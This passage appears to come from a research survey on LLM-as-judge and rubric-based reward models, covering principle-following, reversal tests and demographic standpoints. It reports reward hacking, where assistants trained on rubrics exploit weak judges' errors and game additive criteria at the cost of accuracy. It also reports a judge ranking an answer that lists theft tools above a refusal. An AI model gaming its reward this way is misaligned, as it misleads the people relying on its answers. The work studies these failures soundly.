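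Kawabata and Sugawara tried to prevent this harm by training a judge to label each rubric helpful or misleading and to ignore the misleading ones. The Qwen judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which poor answers often look polished, rose from 81.3% to 87.8%. This design is sensible when one answer is simply better, but it could be a handicap when judging from a standpoint, because a rubric counts as misleading if it pushes the verdict away from the annotators' choice. An instruction to judge from Tom's standpoint would count as misleading whenever Tom disagreed with the annotators.

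### How RewardAnything learns to follow a principle

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that SALMON's reward model and synthetic training data were not available to other researchers, and that SALMON's creators had not systematically tested how it handled unfamiliar principles. In response, they introduce their own model and a benchmark, RABench. They wrote 200 principles by hand in five classes: content, structure, tone, logic and style. One principle favours relevant examples and another favours an encouraging tone. They used 150 principles for training and kept 50 for the benchmark.

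For each combination of a principle and a request, ten language models answered the request under instructions to follow the principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle, and ranked all the answers. An algorithm searched each judge's ranking for the longest sequence of answers whose order was supported by enough judges, for example three of the four. This sequence formed the core of the consensus label.

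Two people checked each ranking in the benchmark, though not in the training data, and the researchers kept only the rankings that both accepted. That left 1,002, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The two annotators agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Like Fleiss' kappa, this measure allows for chance agreement, which here works out at about 74%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.89 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.57$$

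Chance agreement would be that high if each annotator accepted about 85% of the rankings. The annotators were also checking a finished ranking, which is easier than making one and may encourage people to agree with it. So the labels are best read as the shared opinion of four language models, minus the cases that people found plainly wrong.

The judge is itself a language model, Qwen3-8B. GRPO usually trains an assistant on a judge's scores, but here it trains the judge:

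1. The judge receives a principle, a request and the candidate answers.
2. It writes 20 evaluations of them, each with some reasoning, a score for every answer and a ranking.
3. A fixed formula compares each evaluation with the consensus label and gives it a reward.
4. GRPO measures each reward against the group's average and spread, which gives the evaluation's *advantage*.
5. Training makes the text of evaluations with a positive advantage more likely, and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely.

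With only four evaluations and rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average would be 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.14. The advantages would be +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. For each token, or piece of a word, the last step then tries to increase

$$\min\bigl(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\bigr)$$

Here Â is the advantage of the evaluation that contains the token, and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in a good evaluation brings no further gain once it is 20% more likely than before, which limits how much a single round can change the judge. GRPO averages this quantity over all tokens and evaluations, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

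The reward in the third step has two parts:

$$r = 0.15\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.85\,r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

The format part checks that the evaluation includes reasoning, that a program can read it, that it covers the candidate answers, and that its ranking matches its own scores. The accuracy part compares the evaluation with the consensus and penalizes some mistakes more than others. For example, if the consensus scores are 5, 2 and 1, the judge loses more credit for swapping the top two answers than for swapping the bottom two. The judge also gets partial credit for scores that are nearly right, and for matching the overall ranking and the spread of the scores.

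Its prompt instructs it to put the principle above "typical general preferences", but not to endorse harmful content. In one published example, the principle calls for gentle teasing and the user asks how to steal a PlayStation. The judge gave its top scores to two playful answers that discouraged theft. It gave a serious refusal 1 out of 5 because it contained no humour, and gave 2 to an answer that opened playfully and then began listing tools for the theft. An ordinary safety preference would have ranked the refusal above the answer that listed tools. One chosen example is little evidence of how often this happens, but here the principle evidently affected the scores as well as the reasoning.

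### How much of the score is general quality

On RABench, the trained judge did almost as well as GPT-4.1, a far more powerful model. Random guessing would get about 50%.

| Judge | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| FsfairX, a scalar reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| Same training, but no principles in training or use | 67.4% |
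| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example evaluations, made Qwen3-8B worse. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model memorised the examples. Data about principles is evidently not enough without a suitable training method.

A judge that never saw a principle still got 67.4% of the pairs right. RewardAnything beats guessing by 31.9 points, so a judge could get a little over half of that margin without reading any principle. The other 14.5 points are good evidence that principles change verdicts, because the two judges must have disagreed on at least 14.5% of the pairs, and differences in wording alone could not produce that.

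FsfairX may have reached 71.4% by judging general quality alone. Yu and colleagues say that the scalar models received the principle in a separate test on RM-Bench, but don't make clear whether they also received it on RABench. If FsfairX didn't receive it, general quality accounts for about two-thirds of RewardAnything's margin over guessing. Otherwise, part of FsfairX's score may come from the principle. Two other scalar models scored only 63.0% and 64.8%, so I would put more weight on the judge trained without principles, where there is no such doubt.

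Judging by general quality works well on this benchmark because the answers come from models of very different strength. The paper lists models ranging from Gemma3-1B to GPT-4.1. All the answers were attempts to follow the principle, and a stronger model will usually follow it better and also write a better answer in other ways. A judge that can recognise a strong model's writing will therefore often be right. RM-Bench avoids this problem by taking both answers in a pair from the same model.

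The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 (80.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (72.8%) helped make the labels they were scored against. RewardAnything learned from labels by the same four models that produced the test labels, so its 81.9% measures how well a small model can predict their shared interpretation of principles it wasn't trained on. People might interpret those principles differently.

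### A check against human labels

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew their principles from 40,821 samples in which annotators had written a paragraph of feedback on each answer. DeepSeek-V3 turned each paragraph into principles, each marked yes or no, such as "code readability: no", and had to cite the passage supporting each one. The researchers dropped principles that an answer only partly met. They then kept a principle only if every other annotator of that answer had raised a similar one, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000.

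This last filter helps make the labels reliable by screening out individual quirks. It also removes anything that mattered to only one annotator, which is where differences of standpoint would show up.

The resulting reward model takes a conversation and a principle and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. The reward is the log-odds of a yes, so a probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2 and 0.6 gives about 0.4. Wang and colleagues built a fast version that outputs a single word and a generative version that reasons before answering.

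PrincipleBench is a test set of 487 samples covering seven principles, such as accuracy, clarity and avoiding repetition. In each sample, all three human annotators agreed that one answer satisfied the principle and the other did not.

| Reward model | Reads the principle | Score on PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fast yes/no model | Yes | 91.6% |
| Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data | No | 89.5% |
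| Generative yes/no model | Yes | 83.8% |
| RewardAnything | Yes | 73.5% |

The gap between the top two models is about ten samples. Nearly everyone prefers answers that are accurate and not repetitive, so a model that judges general quality well rarely needs to be told which of the two to check. On accuracy, the Bradley–Terry model even scored slightly higher, 91.5% to 89.4%. The principle helped more with repetition, where the fast model scored 100% and the Bradley–Terry model 89.7%.

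Answer order partly explains RewardAnything's low score, because a judge that compares answers had to pick the right one in both orders. On another benchmark, JudgeBench, its accuracy was 77.1% when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. But order can't explain why the generative yes/no model also did worse than the scalar models, since it rates answers one at a time. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason about mathematics and code check for correctness first, even when the principle concerns something else. If they are right, the default preference affects the judgment partly through the written reasoning.

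A principle can also affect scores for reasons largely unrelated to its meaning. The paper's list of prompts gives "ethical compliance" as the principle for JudgeBench's reasoning questions, which seems an odd choice. The fast model scored 74.5% on those questions, but only 69.4% when the researchers fixed the principle as accuracy of information. Anyone testing standpoints would therefore want a placebo prompt for comparison.

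### From qualities of a text to the interests of a person

The principles in RewardAnything and RLBFF mostly describe qualities of a text. A judge can apply "use an encouraging tone" by looking at the answer, but it must work out what Tom wants before it can judge as him. A principle about tone would probably favour Anna's warm message, and none of RewardAnything's five classes obviously covers whom a message affects.

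Some of the skill of following written principles may carry over to judging from a standpoint, since both require the judge to put an instruction above its default. But RewardAnything did best with principles that settled conflicts between criteria in advance. Yu and colleagues tested this on the hard part of RM-Bench, where correct, concise answers compete with wrong, detailed ones. The judge scored 82.5% when told to consider only accuracy and 81.6% when told to use length only as a tie-breaker, but did notably worse when told that the two mattered equally. A bare list of objectives could even do worse than the principle "Good responses are preferred." A standpoint is closer to the vague end of this range, because "judge as Tom" leaves the judge to decide how to weigh Tom's wish for distance against the kindness of the message.

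Later systems have mainly changed where the criteria come from and what they apply to. *OpenRubrics* (2025) generates rubrics from requests and pairs of answers, combining hard rules with broader principles, and reports an average gain of 6.8% over strong baselines. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) alternates between training a rubric generator and training a judge. *R3* aims for a judge that can work with any rubric. *AdaPRA* (2026) extends the approach to long tasks by AI agents, with a judge that can revise the rubric it receives. This is useful when a rubric is poor, but if the rubric states what Tom wants, a judge that revises it may no longer represent him.

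Softer criteria seem to contribute less. The judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) checks hard rules first and uses its average score on principles only to break ties. Among the 41–42% of pairs that tied on the hard rules, the preferred answer had the higher principle score 58–59% of the time, not far above chance. These pairs may simply be harder to judge, but most standpoints will resemble the soft principles more than the hard rules.

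### Training an assistant on the verdicts

Yu and colleagues also trained an assistant, Qwen3-8B, with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. They wrote one principle, that the assistant should answer safe requests, refuse harmful ones gently, and offer an alternative when it refuses. The training used 2,000 requests and no preference labels. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same requests with Skywork, a scalar reward model that does well on safety.

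The assistant trained on the principle refused slightly fewer safe requests than either the original model or the Skywork version. It still refused most unsafe ones, and more of its refusals were warm and constructive. These results match the principle, which probably contributed to them. But the Skywork version differed in its reward model as well as the principle. A better control would be to train with RewardAnything again under a different principle and see whether the assistant's behavior changed accordingly.

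Wang and colleagues compared two reward models trained on similar data. On Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 44.0% to 55.6% with their generative yes/no model as the reward, and to 47.5% with the Bradley–Terry model. The yes/no model also reasons before it answers, so principles may not explain the whole difference.

Longer rubrics have their own problems. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own weighted rubric. A judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Over training, the model met more of the criteria requiring something to be present, rising from 27.6% to 42.5%, but slightly fewer of those requiring it to avoid errors or unwanted content, falling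 from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The weights are a likely explanation, though the evidence is correlational. Criteria of the "contains X" kind carried 90.2% of the weight, and those of the "avoids Y" kind only 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong. This matters for third parties because their interests often depend on something being avoided, as when Tom's one request was that Anna not write to him.

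Three leading models then compared the trained assistant's medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained assistant on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. If both figures cover the same prompts, the rubric reversed the verdict on at least 64% of them. This is a large effect on the judges' choices, although these pairs were unusually likely to show one because the assistant had been trained to satisfy the rubric. Without the rubric, the judges found the trained assistant's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

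A strong judge supplied the reward in the run that produced these results. A weak judge makes errors that the assistant learns to exploit. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for the medical questions, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria (by weight) early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical error by GPT-4o-mini was to credit a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

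Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the gap between rubric scores and overall quality mainly to what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of it to adding up the criteria. Suppose a rubric for Anna's request has four equal criteria: the message is warm, mentions the birthday, suggests meeting, and respects Tom's wish for distance. The message Anna wanted meets the first three and scores 0.75, losing only a quarter of the score for ignoring Tom's wish. If a message had to meet all four criteria to score at all, it would score 0.

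In experiments on medical questions, training Qwen3-4B on criteria whose scores were added together raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained assistant wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The researchers then grouped the training criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method, which also rewrites the groups and names conditions under which each one fails, scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model. In writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the assistant trained on added scores, so the harm depends on the subject.

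Using several judges helps only with the errors they don't share. *Judging the Judges* (2026) combines judges to make rubric rewards more reliable, and warns that the assistant still inherits any bias the judges share. It also describes a filter that drops the answers on which the judges disagree most, which could remove an answer in which only one judge noticed a real danger. If each judge took a different person's standpoint, the same filter would tend to discard the answers on which those people's interests conflict.

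## Tests in which the stated criterion contradicts the usual preference

A judge can ignore its instructions and still appear to follow them, because developers mostly ask for qualities it already favours. On RewardAnything's benchmark, a judge that was given no principle put two-thirds of the pairs in the right order. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked answers to medical questions, once with five written criteria and once on overall quality alone. The two rankings agreed on the better answer in 91.5% of pairs. Perhaps the judges followed the criteria but would have preferred the same answers without them, or perhaps they barely used the criteria. To tell which, an experimenter needs a criterion that contradicts the judge's usual preference.

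A reversal test judges each pair of answers under two opposed criteria, so one of them must contradict the judge's usual preference. If the judge always follows that preference, it picks the same answer both times and is right once and wrong once. Its accuracy is then 50%, even if its critiques discuss the criterion thoughtfully.

The two accuracies also show how often the verdict must have reversed. If a judge is right on a share a of the pairs under one criterion and on a share b under its opposite, then

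$$\text{share of pairs reversed correctly} \ \ge\ a + b - 1$$

For example, a judge that is right on 90% of pairs in one direction and 80% in the other makes at least one mistake on at most 30% of pairs, so it reverses correctly on at least 70%.

### Pairs written so that the preference reverses

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built over 20,000 examples this way. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two answers and two contexts, and each context made a different answer the better one. For example, one request was for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and one answer covered nutrition and history while the other covered the economics of the topping.

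Each context was either a criterion or a scenario. A criterion stated what mattered, such as the economic impact on the food industry. A scenario described the person asking, such as a student preparing for a business studies competition, and the judge had to infer what that person needed. Without context, every judge scored about 50%, as the design guarantees.

| Judge | Given a criterion | Given a scenario |
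|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same Mistral model after training on such pairs | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 examples) | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Even the untrained judges used the criteria heavily. The scenarios are closer to a standpoint, and GPT-4 Turbo lost 15 points on them, while people lost only two.

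Pitis and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label the test pairs as five invented users would. Without a profile, the trained Mistral model agreed with the third user's labels only 31.3% of the time, so its default preferences usually contradicted that user's. With the profile, it agreed 81.5% of the time. But the labels were GPT-4 Turbo's guesses, and it matched them only 73.8% of the time on average when it scored the answers one at a time with the profiles in its prompt.

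Both pizza answers were reasonable, so a judge had little default preference to overcome. In a harder test, the researchers took human votes from Chatbot Arena and told the judges to rate poor answers higher. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the voters fell from 72.0% to 39.3%; a complete reversal would have lowered it to 28.0%. The instruction had almost no effect on the small model Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose agreement fell only from 72.7% to 69.8%, although it had scored 85.0% on the pairs with criteria. A judge that can apply a stated criterion to two good answers may still be unable to set aside a strong preference.

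### Real comparisons, with criteria for both sides

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, took 10,794 comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where users vote between two models' answers. They kept English requests for creative or everyday help that didn't depend on technical accuracy. Two annotators reread 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases.

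GPT-4o then read each request with its two answers and wrote two lists of criteria, one favouring each answer. The criteria had to be general, with no details from the particular case. Each list had between four and five criteria on average. The researchers grouped all the criteria by meaning and found no separation between those for winning answers and those for losing ones. Some users had voted for detail and others for brevity.

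Each comparison with a clear winner thus gave two test items with the same answers, one with criteria that agreed with the user's vote and one with criteria that opposed it. The table gives results for 980 comparisons on topics excluded from training. The last column applies the formula above.

| Judge | Criteria agree with the vote | Criteria oppose the vote | Gap | Reversed correctly, at least |
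|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% | 6.4 | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% | 11.8 | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 78.6% | 7.6 | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-4B without criteria | 59.5% | 40.5% | 19.0 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 97.0% | 97.5% | −0.5 | 94.5% |

GPT-4.1 correctly picked opposite winners on at least 85% of the pairs, which suggests that instructions change a judge's verdicts as well as its wording.

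The gap between the two accuracies measures how much a preference shared with the voters still affects the verdict, but it probably understates the effect of the judge's own preference. Without criteria, Qwen3-4B agreed with the voter only 59.5% of the time, so on the other 40.5% of pairs, the criteria that opposed the vote favored the answer the model already preferred. If the model's own preference explains the whole gap, dividing the 7.6 points by the difference between 59.5% and 40.5% gives a loss of about 40 points of accuracy when the criteria oppose the model's own choice. This is an upper estimate, because GPT-4o may also have widened the gap by writing less apt criteria for the less popular answers. Sorting the pairs by each judge's own default choice would show how large the effect is.

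Fine-tuning removed the gap, which shows that the opposing criteria were clear enough to apply and that the other judges' lower accuracy on them wasn't simply a fault in the test. The training data contained comparisons in both directions, so a fixed preference didn't help predict the label. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model without showing it the criteria, it scored 64.6% and 35.4%, so it hadn't found a shortcut in the answers.

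The default preference may remain even when the accuracy gap disappears. The judge's log-odds are the sum of a shared part u and a part v that the instruction adds. If u is 0.5 and v is either 2 or −2, accuracy is about 92% when the criterion agrees with the default and 82% when it contradicts it. If training doubles the criterion's effect to 4 and leaves u unchanged, the accuracies become about 99% and 97%. The gap shrinks from over ten points to about two, but the default is as strong as before and could still decide cases where the criteria are weak.

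The fine-tuned model is also not strictly a generative reward model, because it outputs a probability from the criteria and both answers without writing an assessment. Much of the improvement depended on processing the two answers together, since a version that scored each answer separately reached only 78.4% and 76.0%.

### Incomplete and conflicting criteria

Users rarely describe their preferences completely, so Jia and colleagues degraded the opposing side's lists of criteria in three ways. They removed criteria until fewer than two remained on average, added irrelevant ones, or replaced some with criteria that favoured the other answer.

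| Judge | Full list | Some removed | Irrelevant ones added | Some replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 83.5% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 74.8% | 75.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.6% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 97.5% | 94.1% | 95.9% | 93.5% |

Scores fell most when criteria conflicted, by 17 points for GPT-4.1 and almost 20 for Gemini. The researchers treated all criteria as equally important and kept most of the original ones, so the correct answer was whichever did better on more criteria. A judge that thought one criterion mattered more than three others would lose points for a defensible opinion.

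In a last demonstration, the fine-tuned model compared 12 language models' answers with a common baseline on 522 everyday requests. It ranked the 12 models once for in-depth, detailed answers and once for concise, readable ones. Kendall's τ between the rankings was −0.83, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. Of the 66 pairs of models, 59 reversed order. DeepSeek-R1 went from first to last and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from last to first. However, length is easy to recognise, and these rankings came from the trained classifier rather than a prompted judge.

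One weakness of the study is that GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading the answers, so a judge could do well by matching each list of criteria to the answer it describes. The researchers also didn't repeat the comparisons with the answers swapped, although the correct answer came first about as often as second. Most importantly, the criteria describe attributes of a text, as RewardAnything's principles do, and not the interests of a person such as Tom.

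### Judges tested in 2026

Newer judges respond strongly to changes in a written standard. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had five of them decide whether an AI agent's recorded actions were safe, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. GPT-5.6-sol changed 59% of its verdicts, and all 118 changes went from unsafe to safe. Across the five judges, 515 of 516 changes went in that direction.

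Rewording cannot explain these results. Weng and colleagues tested rewrites of the policy that three annotators certified as preserving its meaning. GPT-5.6-sol changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than on a repeat run with the same wording. Gemini 3 Flash was the most sensitive to rewrites. Changes to sentence structure alone increased the share of verdicts it changed by 10.4 percentage points over a repeat run, while the lenient policy changed 35% of its verdicts.

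The verdicts changed in the right direction, but it is harder to tell whether the right number changed. Under the same two policies, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 70.5%, and these rates are unlikely to both be correct. A lenient policy also makes every record more likely to pass, so its effect is close to a uniform shift.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a better test of how a judge ranks answers. It has 1,097 sets of four answers that differ in style, such as in formality or technical detail. For each set, a language model wrote four versions of the user's request, each suited to a different answer. In one set, the user wants a precise legal definition of armed robbery in one version and an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop in another. A judge that preferred the same answer for all four versions would be right a quarter of the time.

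The best of 24 judges, a prompted Qwen3-235B that ranked all four answers at once, picked the right one 49.3% of the time. A much smaller scalar reward model scored 49.2% and ordered 70% of pairs correctly. By the same reasoning as before, the scalar model's preference must have reversed correctly on at least 40% of pairs. These results are far below those of Jia and colleagues, probably because the judge has to infer the preference from the request instead of reading it in a list. The labels are also less certain because language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the sets.

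The large prompted judges were also unstable. Qwen3-235B ranked the four answers the same way under all three wordings of a request only 16.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the scalar model. Some of Qwen3-235B's apparent response to the user's preference may therefore be a response to phrasing.

The most discouraging result comes from a weak judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took medical conversations from the HealthBench dataset, kept the assistant's answer fixed and reversed one criterion. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly changed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. In nearly all the other cases, it marked the answer as failing both versions of the criterion.

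This looks more like an inability to apply criteria than loyalty to a preferred answer. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and swapped an answer that met it for one that didn't, the verdict changed correctly in only 37.7% of cases and changed the wrong way in 17.8%. Some verdicts that an answer fails both a criterion and its reverse may be correct, since an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "gives the right dose" and "gives a wrong dose". The researchers checked by hand that the reversed criteria had the opposite meaning, but that doesn't guarantee that every answer meets one or the other.

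*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers given to judges with ones that conflicted with the judges' knowledge. Even strong models often failed to mark against the new references in otherwise trivial cases. Correcting a faulty reference may be right when marking answers, but it would be a problem in a judge whose task is to represent someone with mistaken beliefs.

### Rubrics that leave the winner open

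In a reversal test, the criterion always favors one answer, but real instructions often don't. Suppose a rubric says, without giving weights, that a reply to Anna should be warm, ready to send and respectful of Tom's request. The message she asked for meets the first two criteria and the advice to wait meets only the last, so the rubric doesn't settle which reply is better. The message wins if the criteria count equally, but the advice wins if respecting Tom's request carries 60% of the weight and the others 20% each.

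Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, make this precise. For each criterion k, let x_k be +1 if only answer A meets it, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are equal. Let W be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The rubric supports a win for A only if A comes out ahead under all of them:

$$\sum_k w_k x_k > 0 \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

In *silent value completion*, the rubric doesn't determine a winner, but the judge names one without stating the extra assumption it used.

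TradeoffBench measures how often this happens, using simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Each answer passes or fails each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. The prompt gave the judge a strict Pareto rule, under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The judge had to call the answers equal if they were level on all five criteria, and call the winner undetermined if each was better on at least one. The prompt forbade weights, priorities and majority voting.

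In the controlled version, the judge saw only a list stating, for each criterion, whether A alone passed, B alone passed or the two were the same. It did not see the answers, so any mistake came from applying the rule rather than from misreading the text. Six open models, running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly judged all 2,855 cases with a clear winner or a complete tie. In the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner at rates ranging from 8.9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81.1% for GLM-4-9B.

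Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two answers to see which of these choices were stable. Many weren't. On 766 of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose the same label, A or B, in both orders, which meant it chose a different answer each time. But in 577 cases across the models, the judge chose the same answer in both orders, and it was always the one that passed more criteria, even though the prompt prohibited choosing on that basis.

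Reasoning prevents most of these errors when the rule is explicit. With reasoning, three open models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicting lists. The more capable GPT-6.1-sol read the full answers in 200 conflicting pairs, in both orders, and never named a winner under the explicit rule. When the prompt didn't say how to handle trade-offs, it named one in 176 of the 400 judgments. It recorded a conflict every time in its own account of the criteria, but in 119 of those 176 judgments it gave no reason for favoring one side. The required output format also changed, so the instruction may not account for all of the difference.

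A clear rule doesn't change how a judge scores each criterion. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs in which four human raters agreed that each answer was better than the other in helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness. Under the explicit Pareto rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Those 16 judgments followed the rule, because the model's own scores put one answer ahead or level on every criterion. A general preference for one answer could have raised all its scores together, but the model may also have noticed things the raters missed.

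### How the default fills the gaps

An instruction controls the verdict only on the points it covers, and the judge's default preference decides the rest. That default consists largely of how much weight the judge gives each attribute of an answer. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on the separate attributes 85.9% of the time. On a request for a home workout, for example, 19 judges all rated one answer more specific, but split 8 to 11 over which was better overall.

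The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. The estimates were stable within a judge but differed considerably between judges. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Different weights don't fully explain the judges' disagreements, since judges that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. But two judges with the same rubric can assess the answers the same way and still reach opposite verdicts, because the rubric names the criteria without ranking them.

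One remedy is to set the weight of each attribute separately instead of leaving it to the judge. Cao and colleagues kept the judges' comparisons on each attribute and fitted new weights to a set of reference choices. Average agreement with held-out reference choices rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. In a test on four judges with six attributes each, fitting the weights worked better than listing the same attributes in a rubric for three judges and about equally well for the fourth. The method requires a record of the choices the developer wants to match, which for Tom means Tom's own past choices.

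"Judge as Tom" gives no criteria or weights, so a judge could follow it and still decide almost everything by its default preferences. Counting criteria would often favour the user, because most criteria one can list for a good answer concern what the user asked for.

A judge that knows how much weight a person gives each criterion could still fail to match that person's preference if it scores the criteria itself. Pan and colleagues showed this with human ratings alone, using 2,707 comparisons in which raters scored two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also chose an overall winner. The Pareto rule contradicted a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when it used that rater's own scores, but 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of the three other raters of the same pair. The rule and the criteria were the same in both cases, but people disagreed about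 which answer was more helpful or truthful.

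## Comparing prompted judges with the people they are asked to represent

If a judge rates Anna's message less favourably when given Tom's standpoint, the only way to tell whether it represented him or a stereotype is to compare its judgments with the real choices of Tom, or of people in his position. Labels written by a language model can't replace those choices, because a judge that shares the model's stereotypes scores well by repeating them.

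Personalisation scores from models also tend to mix fit to the user with general answer quality. *APM* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to rate how well answers suited a user, though the models writing the answers had no information about that user. Answers from Qwen3.5-27B still scored 16% to 30% higher for personalisation than those from the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. Scores also rose when the prompt told the answering model to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about them.

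### Whose ratings a judge matches without a profile

Occhipinti and colleagues used the similarity score described earlier to compare judges with real groups of annotators. The score is 1 when the judge's ratings and the group's have the same distribution. On a five-point scale, a change of 0.01 in the score corresponds to moving 4% of the judge's probability by one point.

The human data came from 971 annotators, who gave 43,402 ratings of 7,210 English texts. They rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were. The annotators also reported their gender, age, race and education.

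The judges were 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were *base* models, trained mainly to predict text. The other twelve were *instruction-tuned*, or trained further to follow requests, and included a counterpart to each base model. Developers usually build judges on instruction-tuned models.

Each prompt showed a text and five lettered options, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each letter. In the profile condition, the prompt also stated one or two attributes, as in "You are 35 to 39 years old."

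Without a profile, the judges best matched White and college-educated annotators. The average gap in similarity between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The second gap is like moving 19% of the probability by one point. The judges matched men and women about equally well. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

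The order of the groups is more reliable than the size of the gaps. Many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, and a single rating is harder to match than a range of several. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rater per group for each text, the gaps shrank, and a few reversed for base models. For instruction-tuned models, the racial gap kept its direction in every case.

The default also depends on the task. On offensiveness, nine of the twelve instruction-tuned judges were closest to people with a high-school education or less. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found similar variation among content-moderation models. The model profiles it built from three of its datasets were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. With a fourth dataset, the closest group varied by model.

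### What a demographic profile changes

Adding a profile moved 10 of the 11 base models closer to the groups it named. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it moved 5 closer and 5 further away and made no difference to 2, so the average effect was close to zero.

When Occhipinti and colleagues compared only the judge's most likely rating with the group's most common one, the base models' average gain rose from 0.014 to 0.032. The profiles had therefore changed which ratings the models gave the most probability, as well as how widely the models spread probability across the ratings.

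Larger models were better judges but no better at using a profile. Among instruction-tuned models, size correlated strongly with similarity to the annotators (r = 0.85), but across all 23 models it had almost no correlation with the effect of a profile (r = 0.016). In the earlier sum, scale seems to improve u, the judge's shared assessment of the text, but not v, the part that a standpoint adds.

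For instruction-tuned models, the average effect of profiles was near zero, but the direction of the effect differed between groups. Profiles moved the judges slightly closer to White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, but further from Asian annotators, women, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black annotators. Telling a judge that it was Black lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.033 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.048).

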